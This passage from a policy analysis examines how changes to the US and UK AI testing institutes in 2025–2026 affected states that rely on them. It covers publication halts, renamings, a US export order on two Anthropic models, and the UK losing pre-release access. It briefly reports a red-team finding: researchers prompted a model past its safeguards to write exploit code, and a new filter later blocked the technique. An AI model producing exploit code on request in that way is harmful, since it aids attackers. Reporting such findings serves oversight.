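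White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the halt in the reply that Hindustan Times printed. She praised Cairncross and said the entire administration was working closely together.

Other evidence makes the report credible. Senator Budd and Representative Khanna, who belong to opposite parties, both responded to the halt. The report is also consistent with a national security memorandum of 5 June, in which Trump told the defence and energy secretaries and two intelligence chiefs to work with industry on protecting advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. The memorandum's section on AI threats left the centre out, according to Hindustan Times.

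The centre published two assessments in July, shortly before the 60 days for designing the testing system ended on 1 August. One covered GLM-5.2, and the other, produced with the UK institute, covered Kimi K3. NIST described the K3 results as preliminary and explained that the way the model was hosted had limited which cyber tests the institutes could run. As of 4 December 2026, the K3 assessment was still the latest one the centre was known to have published. This is almost the opposite of what would be expected if officials had wanted a pause only while agencies carried out the order, since the centre would then have been quiet until August and resumed afterwards.

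The Associated Press report *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), published on 8 November, says the centre had "stopped publishing its research". That seems right for the autumn but overlooks the two assessments the centre published in July. Officials may have exempted assessments of Chinese models, which they had reasons to publicise. Or they may have lifted the halt, and the loss of the director that summer could explain why nothing more was published. In either case, states that rely on the US centre got no new evaluation from it for four months, while the UK institute published two on GPT-6 Astra alone.

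### Work that continued

The centre kept testing models in private, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Wall Street Journal in June and two unnamed sources who spoke to Transformer in July. Their accounts agree, and they were otherwise worried about the centre's future, which makes the claim more credible.

Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July. Transformer reports that many people think the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The Associated Press mentions departures but gives no number, so it is unclear how much of that talent remained by November.

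The centre had also taken on work that did not involve public reports. NIST's June list includes an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to help evaluate AI at the purchasing stage, and a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit. Checking models before the government buys them gives an agency a steady customer for its tests, which should help it keep its staff and methods.

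In July NIST opened a separate platform, the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it grades models' performance in selected areas using data that only NIST holds. NIST's news page describes what appears to be the same programme as a "sequestered testbed" for researchers, run by its Technology Test and Evaluation Division. The platform might give foreign governments a second source of comparable scores, but it is not an obvious replacement for the centre's work on weapons and cyberattacks.

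### A third director and an unpublished framework

Fall resigned about three months after he took over. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure but gave no reason, Financial Express reported. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director, and the government was still looking for a permanent one in November.

Raman also runs NIST, which gives the centre a small advantage because the June order requires the designers of the testing system to consult NIST's director. But NIST is a much larger agency to manage, and an acting director is usually in a weak position to resist White House pressure or make long-term promises to a foreign institute.

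On 3 August the White House announced that the voluntary testing framework was final. It did not release the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still not public.

The most likely explanation is that the June order classifies the benchmarking process and allows confidentiality and nondisclosure conditions when a company hands over a model. A published threshold would also show developers how to stay just below it and show attackers which abilities worry the NSA. These are inferences from the order, and they do not explain why the whole framework had to stay private. The government could have published the timetable, each agency's responsibilities and the rules for companies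 without revealing any tests.

Officials may also have preferred to keep the framework unpublished because that made it easier to change. Transformer described them in July as still competing for control of the policy. There is no direct evidence that this was the reason.

Because the details of the American government's testing are secret, a foreign regulator can give very little weight to a company's claim that its new model went through the process, even if the testing was excellent. The regulator does not know what the tests covered, how long they lasted or what would have counted as a bad result.

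### The order on "super intelligence" and the name CAISSI

On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the federal government's language. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of an era. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the legal effect is slight. Agencies must use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but for now it means what "artificial intelligence" means in federal law. Existing regulations, contracts and presidential orders keep their wording.

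By the next day, NIST had renamed its general AI page, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*, although the page still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework". By 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The order did not change what the centre tests. The new name is mostly a nuisance for states that rely on the centre, because any laws, guidance or contracts that name it are now out of date for the second time in about sixteen months. The order's plan for a legal definition of "super intelligence" could matter more. The White House science adviser was given 60 days, until late November, to propose a definition and to say whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. Only Congress could adopt the proposal. A narrower definition might remove some systems from the laws that now cover AI. According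 to Arnold & Porter, the order leaves open whether the proposal will be public.

### The move toward the White House

Also on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on controls for frontier models. Each company would monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, pay an outside auditor to check it again, and report to a committee of its own board. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, told the Associated Press that this left an "unclear mission for government evaluators".

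Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and they report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department.

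The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael of the Pentagon will build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The centre might have expected that job because it already had agreements with the companies and knew their models. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk that will cover cyber and biological dangers and "model control and accountability". That last topic is close to loss of control, which Lutnick left out of the centre's instructions in 2025.

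Meanwhile, the centre's line of command seemed to be changing. On 12 October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, carried Reuters' summary of the story, which relied on an unnamed White House official who blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

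A senior Commerce official gave The Information a different account, saying that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre jointly about six months earlier, in the spring. If that is true, the White House did not simply seize the centre from an unwilling department, and Lutnick had already asked Cairncross to help run it before Cairncross reportedly gave his instruction in June. The account calls for some caution because it makes Lutnick look less powerless.

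The Associated Press reported in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked "to informally report to an office of the White House". Its sources were two former government officials, who wanted anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The arrangement the Associated Press describes is looser than the one in The Information's story, and its report does not confirm that the three officials moved. Current and former officials describe a similar shift, so the White House has probably taken closer control, but neither account cites a written order. A foreign government therefore cannot tell who approves the centre's findings.

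The task force met the six companies again on 3 December and set deadlines for the accord. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, another Reuters report, does not mention the centre.

### Political control against political influence

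Critics think the White House is politicising decisions that should belong to specialists. The Associated Press reports that they fear officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues that treating model safety as a national security matter brings secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The events of 2026 lend support to these criticisms, especially the removal of Burns and the halt to reports.

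The evidence of secrecy is much stronger than the evidence of favours to industry. Cairncross and Bessent, who gained most from the June order, wanted more attention to security. The AI companies did not welcome the centre's decline. OpenAI asked for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities, and discussed its importance with officials. But David Sacks, then a White House adviser, warned that overzealous testing could slow releases. There is still no public evidence that anyone changed a finding, though outsiders can hardly check findings that the centre does not publish.

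The opposing argument is that the centre had little influence before. Its staff seem to have tested one of Anthropic's restricted models days before the June export controls took the model offline, but Transformer concludes that the results had little influence on the decision. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies has to listen to the centre. Moving its senior staff closer to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom the NSA director must consult about each covered model, could get its results to the people who decide. The centre was also never legally independent. Its instructions have always come from a president or a commerce secretary, and any administration can reasonably want its own testers to advise it.

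Closeness to the White House might also bring the centre money, which it needs because testing is becoming more laborious. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that checking whether an agent booked the right flight is not enough, since it may have made a serious mistake on the way. Testers have to examine every step. However, Congress sets the centre's budget, and even the House bill that would give it a legal footing would raise its funding only to $20 million. The White House could ask Congress for more, but the June order relied on existing funds.

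The move could make the centre more useful to the American government and less useful to everyone else. Closeness to the head of government need not have that effect. The UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, as Transformer notes. Even so, the institute published its results for two named OpenAI models on 1 December and plans to run the same test on other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

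## What other states did in 2025 and 2026

The changes in London and Washington affected other governments in two main ways. From late 2025, the international network of institutes focused on how to measure AI models well, which helps states with testers more than states without them. Then in June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's newest models. In September, it reportedly asked companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until American officials had tested them. Most governments lobbied Washington for access and kept working with both institutes.

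### The network's new name and purpose

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The ten members stayed the same. All had joined by November 2024, so their membership was not a reaction to the 2025 changes.

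The British and American governments described the network's purpose differently. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said its mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress". NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (February 2026) said the US centre took part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. This follows from the instructions Lutnick gave the centre in 2025, and other governments no doubt pursue their own interests in the network too. The US still remained in the network, and the centre hosted the San Diego meeting ten months after the Paris summit.

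After San Diego, the members published a list of points they agreed on. Evaluators should set clear objectives, explain their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work, estimate their uncertainty, and write headline findings that non-specialists can understand. They should also consider different languages and cultures, because a model's safeguards may work differently across them. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members could not agree on how much information evaluators should share when openness might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. This is probably the most important of these issues for a state that relies on other countries' tests.

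### The first guidance document

Participants in the network's first joint test, of Llama 3.1 in 2024, learned that small differences in method can change a model's scores. When the members met in Seoul in July 2026, they completed a guide that deals with this problem. *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026), cited here under the network's new initials, covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, marks the model's answers.

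An evaluator following the guide first writes down why it is testing and exactly which ability it wants to measure. It then looks for existing benchmarks that measure that ability. A benchmark is no use for comparing the best models if they all score near the top. The evaluator marks every model by the same criteria, though the prompts may differ to suit each model. It also checks a sample of the automatic marks against human judgements.

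The guide doesn't cover tests of safeguards, AI agents, how a model tends to behave, or how much it helps a person carry out a task. Such tests produced many of the institutes' most important findings, including the weak safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mythos Preview's simulated attack on a company network. The guide also doesn't cover how to build a new test or interpret the results. A government with two or three technicians could use the guide to check how well a public model answers medical questions, but it would need much more help to find out whether the model could assist someone making a pathogen. The members plan to pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

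The guide builds mainly on NIST AI 800-2, a draft US guide to the same kind of testing. US methods therefore reached the rest of the network a month after officials reportedly told the US centre to stop publishing its model assessments. Governments can keep using those methods whatever happens to the centre.

### Singapore, Canada, France and Kenya

Singapore's AI Safety Institute has contributed methods to the network. The network's guide recommends Moonshot, a Singaporean set of testing tools, alongside the UK institute's Inspect, and refers readers to a Singaporean manual on testing applications. In 2026 Singapore's institute published a paper on testing whole AI systems instead of the models inside them. A hospital's chatbot, for example, might combine a model with the hospital's own records, instructions and filters, and the combination can fail even if the model did well in laboratory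 tests. According to AISI, the paper covers how to identify the relevant risks, build a realistic test environment and judge both the outcome and the steps that led to it. A government can test products already in use this way, without needing a company to hand over an unreleased model.

Canada's institute had a partnership with the UK institute by 2024 and later backed its Alignment Project. In its own paper, the Canadian institute argues for "maximum transparency" about the purpose and methods of evaluations. It makes exceptions for test questions on weapons and cyberattacks and for details of jailbreaks, because publishing them could help attackers or let developers train models on the answers. The exceptions are sensible, but they cover the subjects on which a state without specialists most needs help. Canada could ask Britain for this material privately, but a state without a similar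 partnership is less likely to get it.

France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) advises evaluators who are short of time, computing power and expertise to first identify the decision a test will inform and the results that would change it. They should then start with a light test and go deeper only if it shows something. This approach would suit a small state, which may need to test only the one or two uses of a model that its ministries are considering.

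Kenya is the network's only African member, and the network has no members in Latin America. The agreement to test in different languages could matter a great deal to Kenya. The US centre's results for Kimi K2 Thinking varied with the language of the question, so a test in English can be a poor guide to how a model will answer a Swahili speaker. The agreement does not specify who will carry out or pay for the extra testing.

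In April 2026 the UK's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. The UK institute had published its evaluation of Mythos Preview that month, and Reuters reported her saying that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute's work. Other governments were evidently still interested in the UK institute despite the US centre's troubles. Six weeks later, they learned how much the institute itself depended on the US government.

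### The American order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme in which approved partners use its models to find and fix security flaws.

On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown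 in Fortune that night.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers prompted the model to read software code and identify flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

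Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If it is right, though, the order did little to stop foreign attackers, because China's Kimi K2.7 could do the same work and remained freely available. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter against the order, partly because its restrictions hampered efforts to find and repair flaws. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that experts also doubted the order was legal, since customers use these models remotely and nobody physically exports them.

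The government relaxed the order in two steps.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general release | Open to a small number of approved partners |
| 12 June | Off for all users | Off for all users |
| 26 June | Still off | The government allows a set of US organisations to use it again |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted |
| 1 July | Available worldwide again | Anthropic still negotiating wider access for foreign partners |

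The controls lasted 18 days. In his letter ending them, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the models, including for any "deemed export" (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). In American law, a deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreigner already in the United States, so the order could apply to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick also confirmed the change publicly (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

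### Who lost access

British users lost both models, and Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend asking the White House for an exemption. The Next Web reported that a source close to Trump had told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* quotes Narayan as saying that "the most advanced AI in the world was cut off for everyone in Britain". Everyone in America was cut off too for the first two weeks, but from 26 June the restrictions favoured Americans, because only US organisations could use Mythos 5.

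The immediate damage was probably modest. The Next Web reports that hospitals, banks and researchers in Britain suddenly lost tools they had built around Fable 5, but the model had been on sale for only three days, and they could still use Anthropic's older models. The order would have done far more harm to a country that had been using the model for a year.

The order did not explicitly name Mythos Preview, the version that Anthropic had shown to selected organisations in April. Some of the roughly 200 organisations with access to it kept that access during the ban, and the industrial security company Dragos confirmed that it was one of them, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. Anthropic had invited the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to join Project Glasswing but then told it that access was no longer possible,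 Techzine reported. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, for defensive use only, after months of negotiation.

The UK institute's testers most likely lost access to both models, because the order covered all foreign nationals and Washington reportedly refused to exempt Britain. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) also describes the American clampdown as restricting access for institutes outside the US. In the House of Lords on 16 June, a minister cited the institute's tests of both models before their release as evidence of Britain's standing with developers, and said that the models were now unavailable worldwide (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Neither her answers nor Anthropic's two statements settle whether the testers kept their access. The institute still had its earlier test results, but it could not have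 checked whether Anthropic's new safeguards worked without regaining access to the model.

### How little the American tests counted

The US centre is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, but the centre's tests of the model seem to have had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer. Chris Fall, then director of the centre, had reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle between people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and former White House adviser David Sacks. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the department to help Anthropic restore access.

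Transformer's conclusion depends on reporting about private discussions, and Anthropic's account suggests that the centre played a larger part in ending the ban. The company trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It says the centre's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Fall also held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on the Monday after the order. His staff's work may well have helped officials justify lifting the controls.

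That would not make the original decision better founded. Anthropic does not say when the centre's testers came to think the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If they already thought so on 12 June, the government overruled its own specialists or did not ask them. If they reached that view later, the government banned the model before it had their full assessment. Either way, a foreign government could not have predicted the ban from the centre's tests, even if it had been able to read them.

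### Dependence on the model as well as the test

Before June 2026, states that relied on a foreign institute worried mainly that it might stop testing or stop publishing its findings. The order added the risk that a country hosting an institute could withdraw the model itself. For example, if a bank regulator in Chile allowed banks to use Fable 5 after reading the UK institute's findings, the banks could lose the model because of a decision in Washington, even if the findings were correct.

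Such a state cannot solve this by choosing the better institute, because the companies whose models Britain's testers examine have to obey the US Commerce Department, even though the testers themselves are independent of it. At the G7 summit in France that month, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk" when critical services depend on a single provider. A country can reduce that risk by using several suppliers, but if they are all American, the US government can still cut off access to all of them at once.

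The Trump administration's long quarrel with Anthropic is a weak explanation for the order. The defence department had called the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and the two were still in court. But within weeks OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request, as Chatham House notes. As insiders expected, the government dropped the restrictions for everyone before it exempted any single country. The British defence think tank RUSI had warned in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the June order "may be the tip of the spear", and events in September supported that warning.

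### The UK institute loses access in September

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving the UK institute access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, though it had given similar American bodies access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a House of Commons committee that no organisation outside the US had the model.

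Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to hold the model back. The Financial Times had described this as unconfirmed, according to the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, but LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* later treated it as fact. Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* points out that the British government avoided criticising the company in public. Privately it was more worried, and the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment in August of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

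Better evidence of American pressure came three weeks later. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with the UK institute until American authorities had tested them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, a senior US official defended the request to Politico as "our policy with every new frontier model". Neither company had replied to ITPro by publication.

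The official may have overstated how consistent the policy was, since the UK institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release that same month. Both could be true if American testers had finished with Astra first. A short delay of that kind would matter little to the British when a company allows months for testing, but could leave them no time to test when it allows two weeks.

The September launches also put states that rely on the institutes in a worse position than the release of Mythos 5.1 had. Foreign organisations could not use Mythos 5.1, so they needed an evaluation of it less urgently. If Politico was right, Anthropic put Opus 5.5 on the market before the one institute that regularly publishes its findings could examine it. The institute could test the released version like any other customer, but it would have had no chance to report problems to Anthropic before the launch.

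### Access restored, for Britain

On 12 October Narayan announced that the UK institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not give a full list. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes the change as reversing a rule that had required White House approval first. Narayan had lobbied for the change, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping ministers and technology executives reach an understanding.

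When reporters asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the newest models, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Seven weeks later the institute published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which gave some support to his confidence. However, he did not describe any binding commitment by Washington, and the companies' agreements with the institute are still voluntary.

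Technical staff at the British and American institutes kept working together throughout this period, and seem to have done so well. The institutes published their joint work on Kimi K3 just over three weeks after the export controls ended, and both countries were members of the network when it completed its guide that July. Officials above the US centre caused the interruptions, which the centre's staff could not prevent.

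### Attempts to depend less on the United States

Britain responded mainly by funding its own industry. Ministers told the Lords that they were investing £1.6 billion: £500 million in a fund for British AI firms and £1.1 billion in a hardware plan. They aimed to control parts of the supply chain that other countries need, which would give Britain bargaining power. They did not promise to build a rival to Fable 5. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, wanted them to go further and train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars".

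A model of that kind would stay available during a dispute with Washington, but it would be unlikely to match the American ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya judged that no model available domestically could compete with Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and that the gap would not close quickly. A national model would also not remove the need for foreign tests, because British companies would presumably keep using American models and criminals could use them against Britain.

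The European Commission objected to the June order, arguing that security was a shared problem and that the American measures should not discriminate against partners. The G7 governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give certain countries access to the most capable models. Chatham House warned that talk of such a scheme would deepen fears of a gap between countries with and without access. The scheme might give a close American ally a more dependable supply of models. Kenya and Chile, which are not in the G7, would depend on being invited.

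Chatham House preferred cooperation within regions and among middle powers, starting with the United Nations dialogue on AI governance. The signatories of the Paris declaration had supported that dialogue. Its first meeting and a new scientific report on AI were both due the week after the controls ended. Such a report can give every government the same evidence, but it cannot replace early tests of a particular model.

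Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor as prime minister, told the UN General Assembly in September that Britain wanted to be an "honest broker" and help write a single set of global standards for frontier AI. He planned to make this the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency. Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in AI, so the plan could bring Britain into conflict with the US government, which decides whether Britain's institute sees new American models in time.

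## Does a change of mandate make a foreign institute unreliable?

Several writers have drawn a similar lesson from the events of 2025 and 2026. The website hey.paris applied it to Australia, whose government announced its own institute in November 2025. It argued that the American institute had "existed at executive discretion", so a new president could give it a new mission. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), both University of Surrey academics, likewise argue that access to the most capable models is a privilege that the country producing them can withdraw within days, even from its allies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that dependence on American or Chinese AI exposes other countries' economies and political systems to "decisions made elsewhere".

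None of them sets this out as a formal argument about testing, and the four needs in the first premise below are not theirs. In that form, the argument has three premises:

1. A relying state needs coverage, disclosure, continuity and independence from a foreign institute.
2. The institute's home government can change all four without consulting the relying state.
3. The relying state cannot quickly replace what it loses.

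The conclusion is that the relying state's assurance about AI models rests on another country's politics.

This follows from the premises, but it is a weaker claim than saying that the institute is unreliable. An institute whose government can change its mandate at short notice may still serve other states for many years, but those states would be unwise to make long-term investments that depend on it.

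### Whether states need the tests that ministers dropped

Defenders of the narrower remits can say that other countries still get the tests they need most. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026) argues that the US centre has "the right focus" and lacks only capacity. An engineered pathogen or a large cyberattack can cross borders, so the British and American governments have their own reasons to test for both risks, and other countries benefit without asking. But the two governments have much less reason to test whether a chatbot in a Nairobi benefits office treats some applicants unfairly.

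These local harms are also the easiest for a small state to test for. hey.paris wanted Australia's institute to find out how the AI systems in government services cope with Indigenous names, regional accents and local regulations. Such tests can be run on a released product and require people who know the country well, but no secret knowledge about weapons. A state with modest means could therefore make up for the loss of British work on bias, which seems to have been small anyway.

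The case for relying on foreign institutes is weaker for loss of control over AI. The UK institute still tests for it, but Lutnick left it out of the US centre's instructions, and few small states could test for it themselves. A broad remit is also of limited use to a state that cannot see the test results, because that state benefits only indirectly, for example when a developer fixes a flaw that the testers found.

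### How free the home government is

The British and American governments made the 2025 changes through ministerial announcements, and the Seoul Statement did not oblige them to warn anyone first. But governments can harm their own interests by making their testing unpredictable.

A government that wants to sell its country's AI abroad has a commercial reason to keep its testing credible. Five Democratic senators raised the risk of losing foreign customers with the Trump administration in August 2026, after the export order against Anthropic. They wrote that companies and governments abroad might "hedge by adopting Chinese or other foreign models" if a "black-box" process in Washington could suddenly cut off American ones, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

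That incentive did not prevent the export order or lead officials to publish the testing framework they completed in August. It may have helped end the order after 18 days, but there is no direct evidence of this.

Politics can also bring testing back. Carvao points out in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that the administration spent a year dismantling Biden's safety arrangements and then began to rebuild early testing. He calls this a "course correction made under pressure" rather than a stable doctrine. A state that relies on this testing might welcome its return, but would have to plan for the policy to change again.

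British policy has been steadier. The institute has survived a change of governing party and a change of prime minister, and it publishes more about dangerous capabilities than it did at first. The same legal weakness has had different results in the two countries, which suggests that a state relying on a foreign institute should judge the host government's record as well as its powers.

### How much a state could replace

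A state that loses a foreign institute's help has more alternatives than it had in 2023. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up institutes since the international network began, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The UK institute's Inspect software comes with more than 100 ready-made evaluations under an open licence.

Some protection does not require evaluations. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term cyber risk comes from how organisations deploy and contain a model. A hospital can limit which files and networks its AI agent can reach, regardless of what any institute has found about the model. This advice is useful to buyers, but it does not stop a criminal from using the same model against the hospital.

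Classified knowledge about weapons and access to unreleased models are much harder to replace. Australia committed $29.9 million to its institute, but money alone will not persuade an American company to hand over a model before release. If the institute can test models only after their worldwide release, its work will be "less prevention than documentation", as hey.paris puts it.

Brookings suggests that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others pool the work that needs scale, including testing. The US might object. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI. According to the draft, joining Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain initiative, was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The likely target was a new Chinese-led organisation, and Reuters could not establish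 whether the department would send the letter. But the wording is broad enough to make a small country hesitate to join a rival testing scheme.

The simplest precaution is to use both existing institutes. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a 20% chance of failing a state that relies on it in any given year. If the two failures were unrelated, both would happen in the same year only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But they are related, because both institutes need access to American companies' models. In September 2026 US officials reportedly asked companies to keep new models from the British until American testers had finished with them. Using both institutes still helps, but the chance of both failing in the same year would be higher than 4%.

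### What happens to findings already published

Renaming an institute does not change the accuracy of its earlier reports. The 2024 evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is still evidence about the version the institutes tested, and a state that relied on it in January 2025 had no reason to discard it in June.

However, some findings go out of date faster than others. A capability result remains true as a minimum, because a model version that could solve a certain cyber challenge in 2024 can still solve it, and better prompts or tools may show that it can do more. A result showing that safeguards withstood every known attack can go out of date the day someone publishes a new jailbreak, even though the model has not changed. Buyers also move to newer versions, so if an institute stopped work tomorrow, its findings would become less useful every month, even those that remained accurate.

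Governments can also withdraw reports they have already published. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office removed all its public reports from its website, including some that had been there for years. The law requires the office to publish its annual reports online. A defence official justified the removal by saying that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses. Officials could easily give a similar reason for removing evaluations of AI models, so a state that relies on them should keep its own copies.

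Saved copies of reports would also help a state notice edits. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July 2026 but gives the developer's market value as of 17 July, so either the date is wrong or someone revised the text later. On 12 August, NIST updated the page with the British and American results for Kimi K3 without listing what changed. On that page, UK AISI and CAISI give GLM-5.2 a score of 24% for building software exploits, compared with 21.4% in the earlier report. The difference is small and may come from an ordinary change in the set-up, but the page does not explain it.

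### Whether the name is a useful signal

Changes of name have been a poor guide to changes in the institutes' work. The UK institute kept testing for loss of control after it was renamed, and the reported halt to American publication in June 2026 came without a new name.

If a state that relies on these institutes had watched only for name changes, it would have reacted in February 2025, when it lost little, and missed the events of June 2026. It would do better to check every few months which models each institute has reported on, and for which risks.

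### Whether its own institute would be safer

A state that builds its own institute is exposed to changes in its own politics instead of another country's. hey.paris recommends a statute for Australia's institute because a future government might care less about regulating AI.

Even well-established agencies can lose their independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions and growing partisan influence will erode neutral technical oversight by independent American agencies. It proposes that a federal clearinghouse accredit private auditors and assign them to AI companies, so that companies could not choose their own. A president might find it harder to redirect these auditors than a government agency, but the clearinghouse would still be a federal body.

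One real advantage of a domestic institute is that the country's own legislators can question its decisions, even if the answers are disappointing. When the weapons reports disappeared, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross could demand answers from the defence secretary. A member of Chile's parliament could question the head of a Chilean institute, but she has no such standing to ask why the US centre stopped publishing.

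*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports Leicht's view that the push for AI sovereignty is a miscalibrated reflex that leaves middle powers on a "permanent periphery". Woodward and Rogoyski are more sympathetic to sovereignty but think only a handful of states could fully achieve it. Both criticisms apply more to training a national model than to hiring a few testers, which costs far less. A small testing team would not make a state independent, but it could read foreign reports critically and check the results that mattered most to the state's own ministries.

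### A purchasing rule, from January 2025 to November 2026

To see how the changes would have affected a decision, suppose that in January 2025 a state allows its ministries to buy a frontier model if either institute has tested it for biological, cyber, bias and loss-of-control risks and the result is available.

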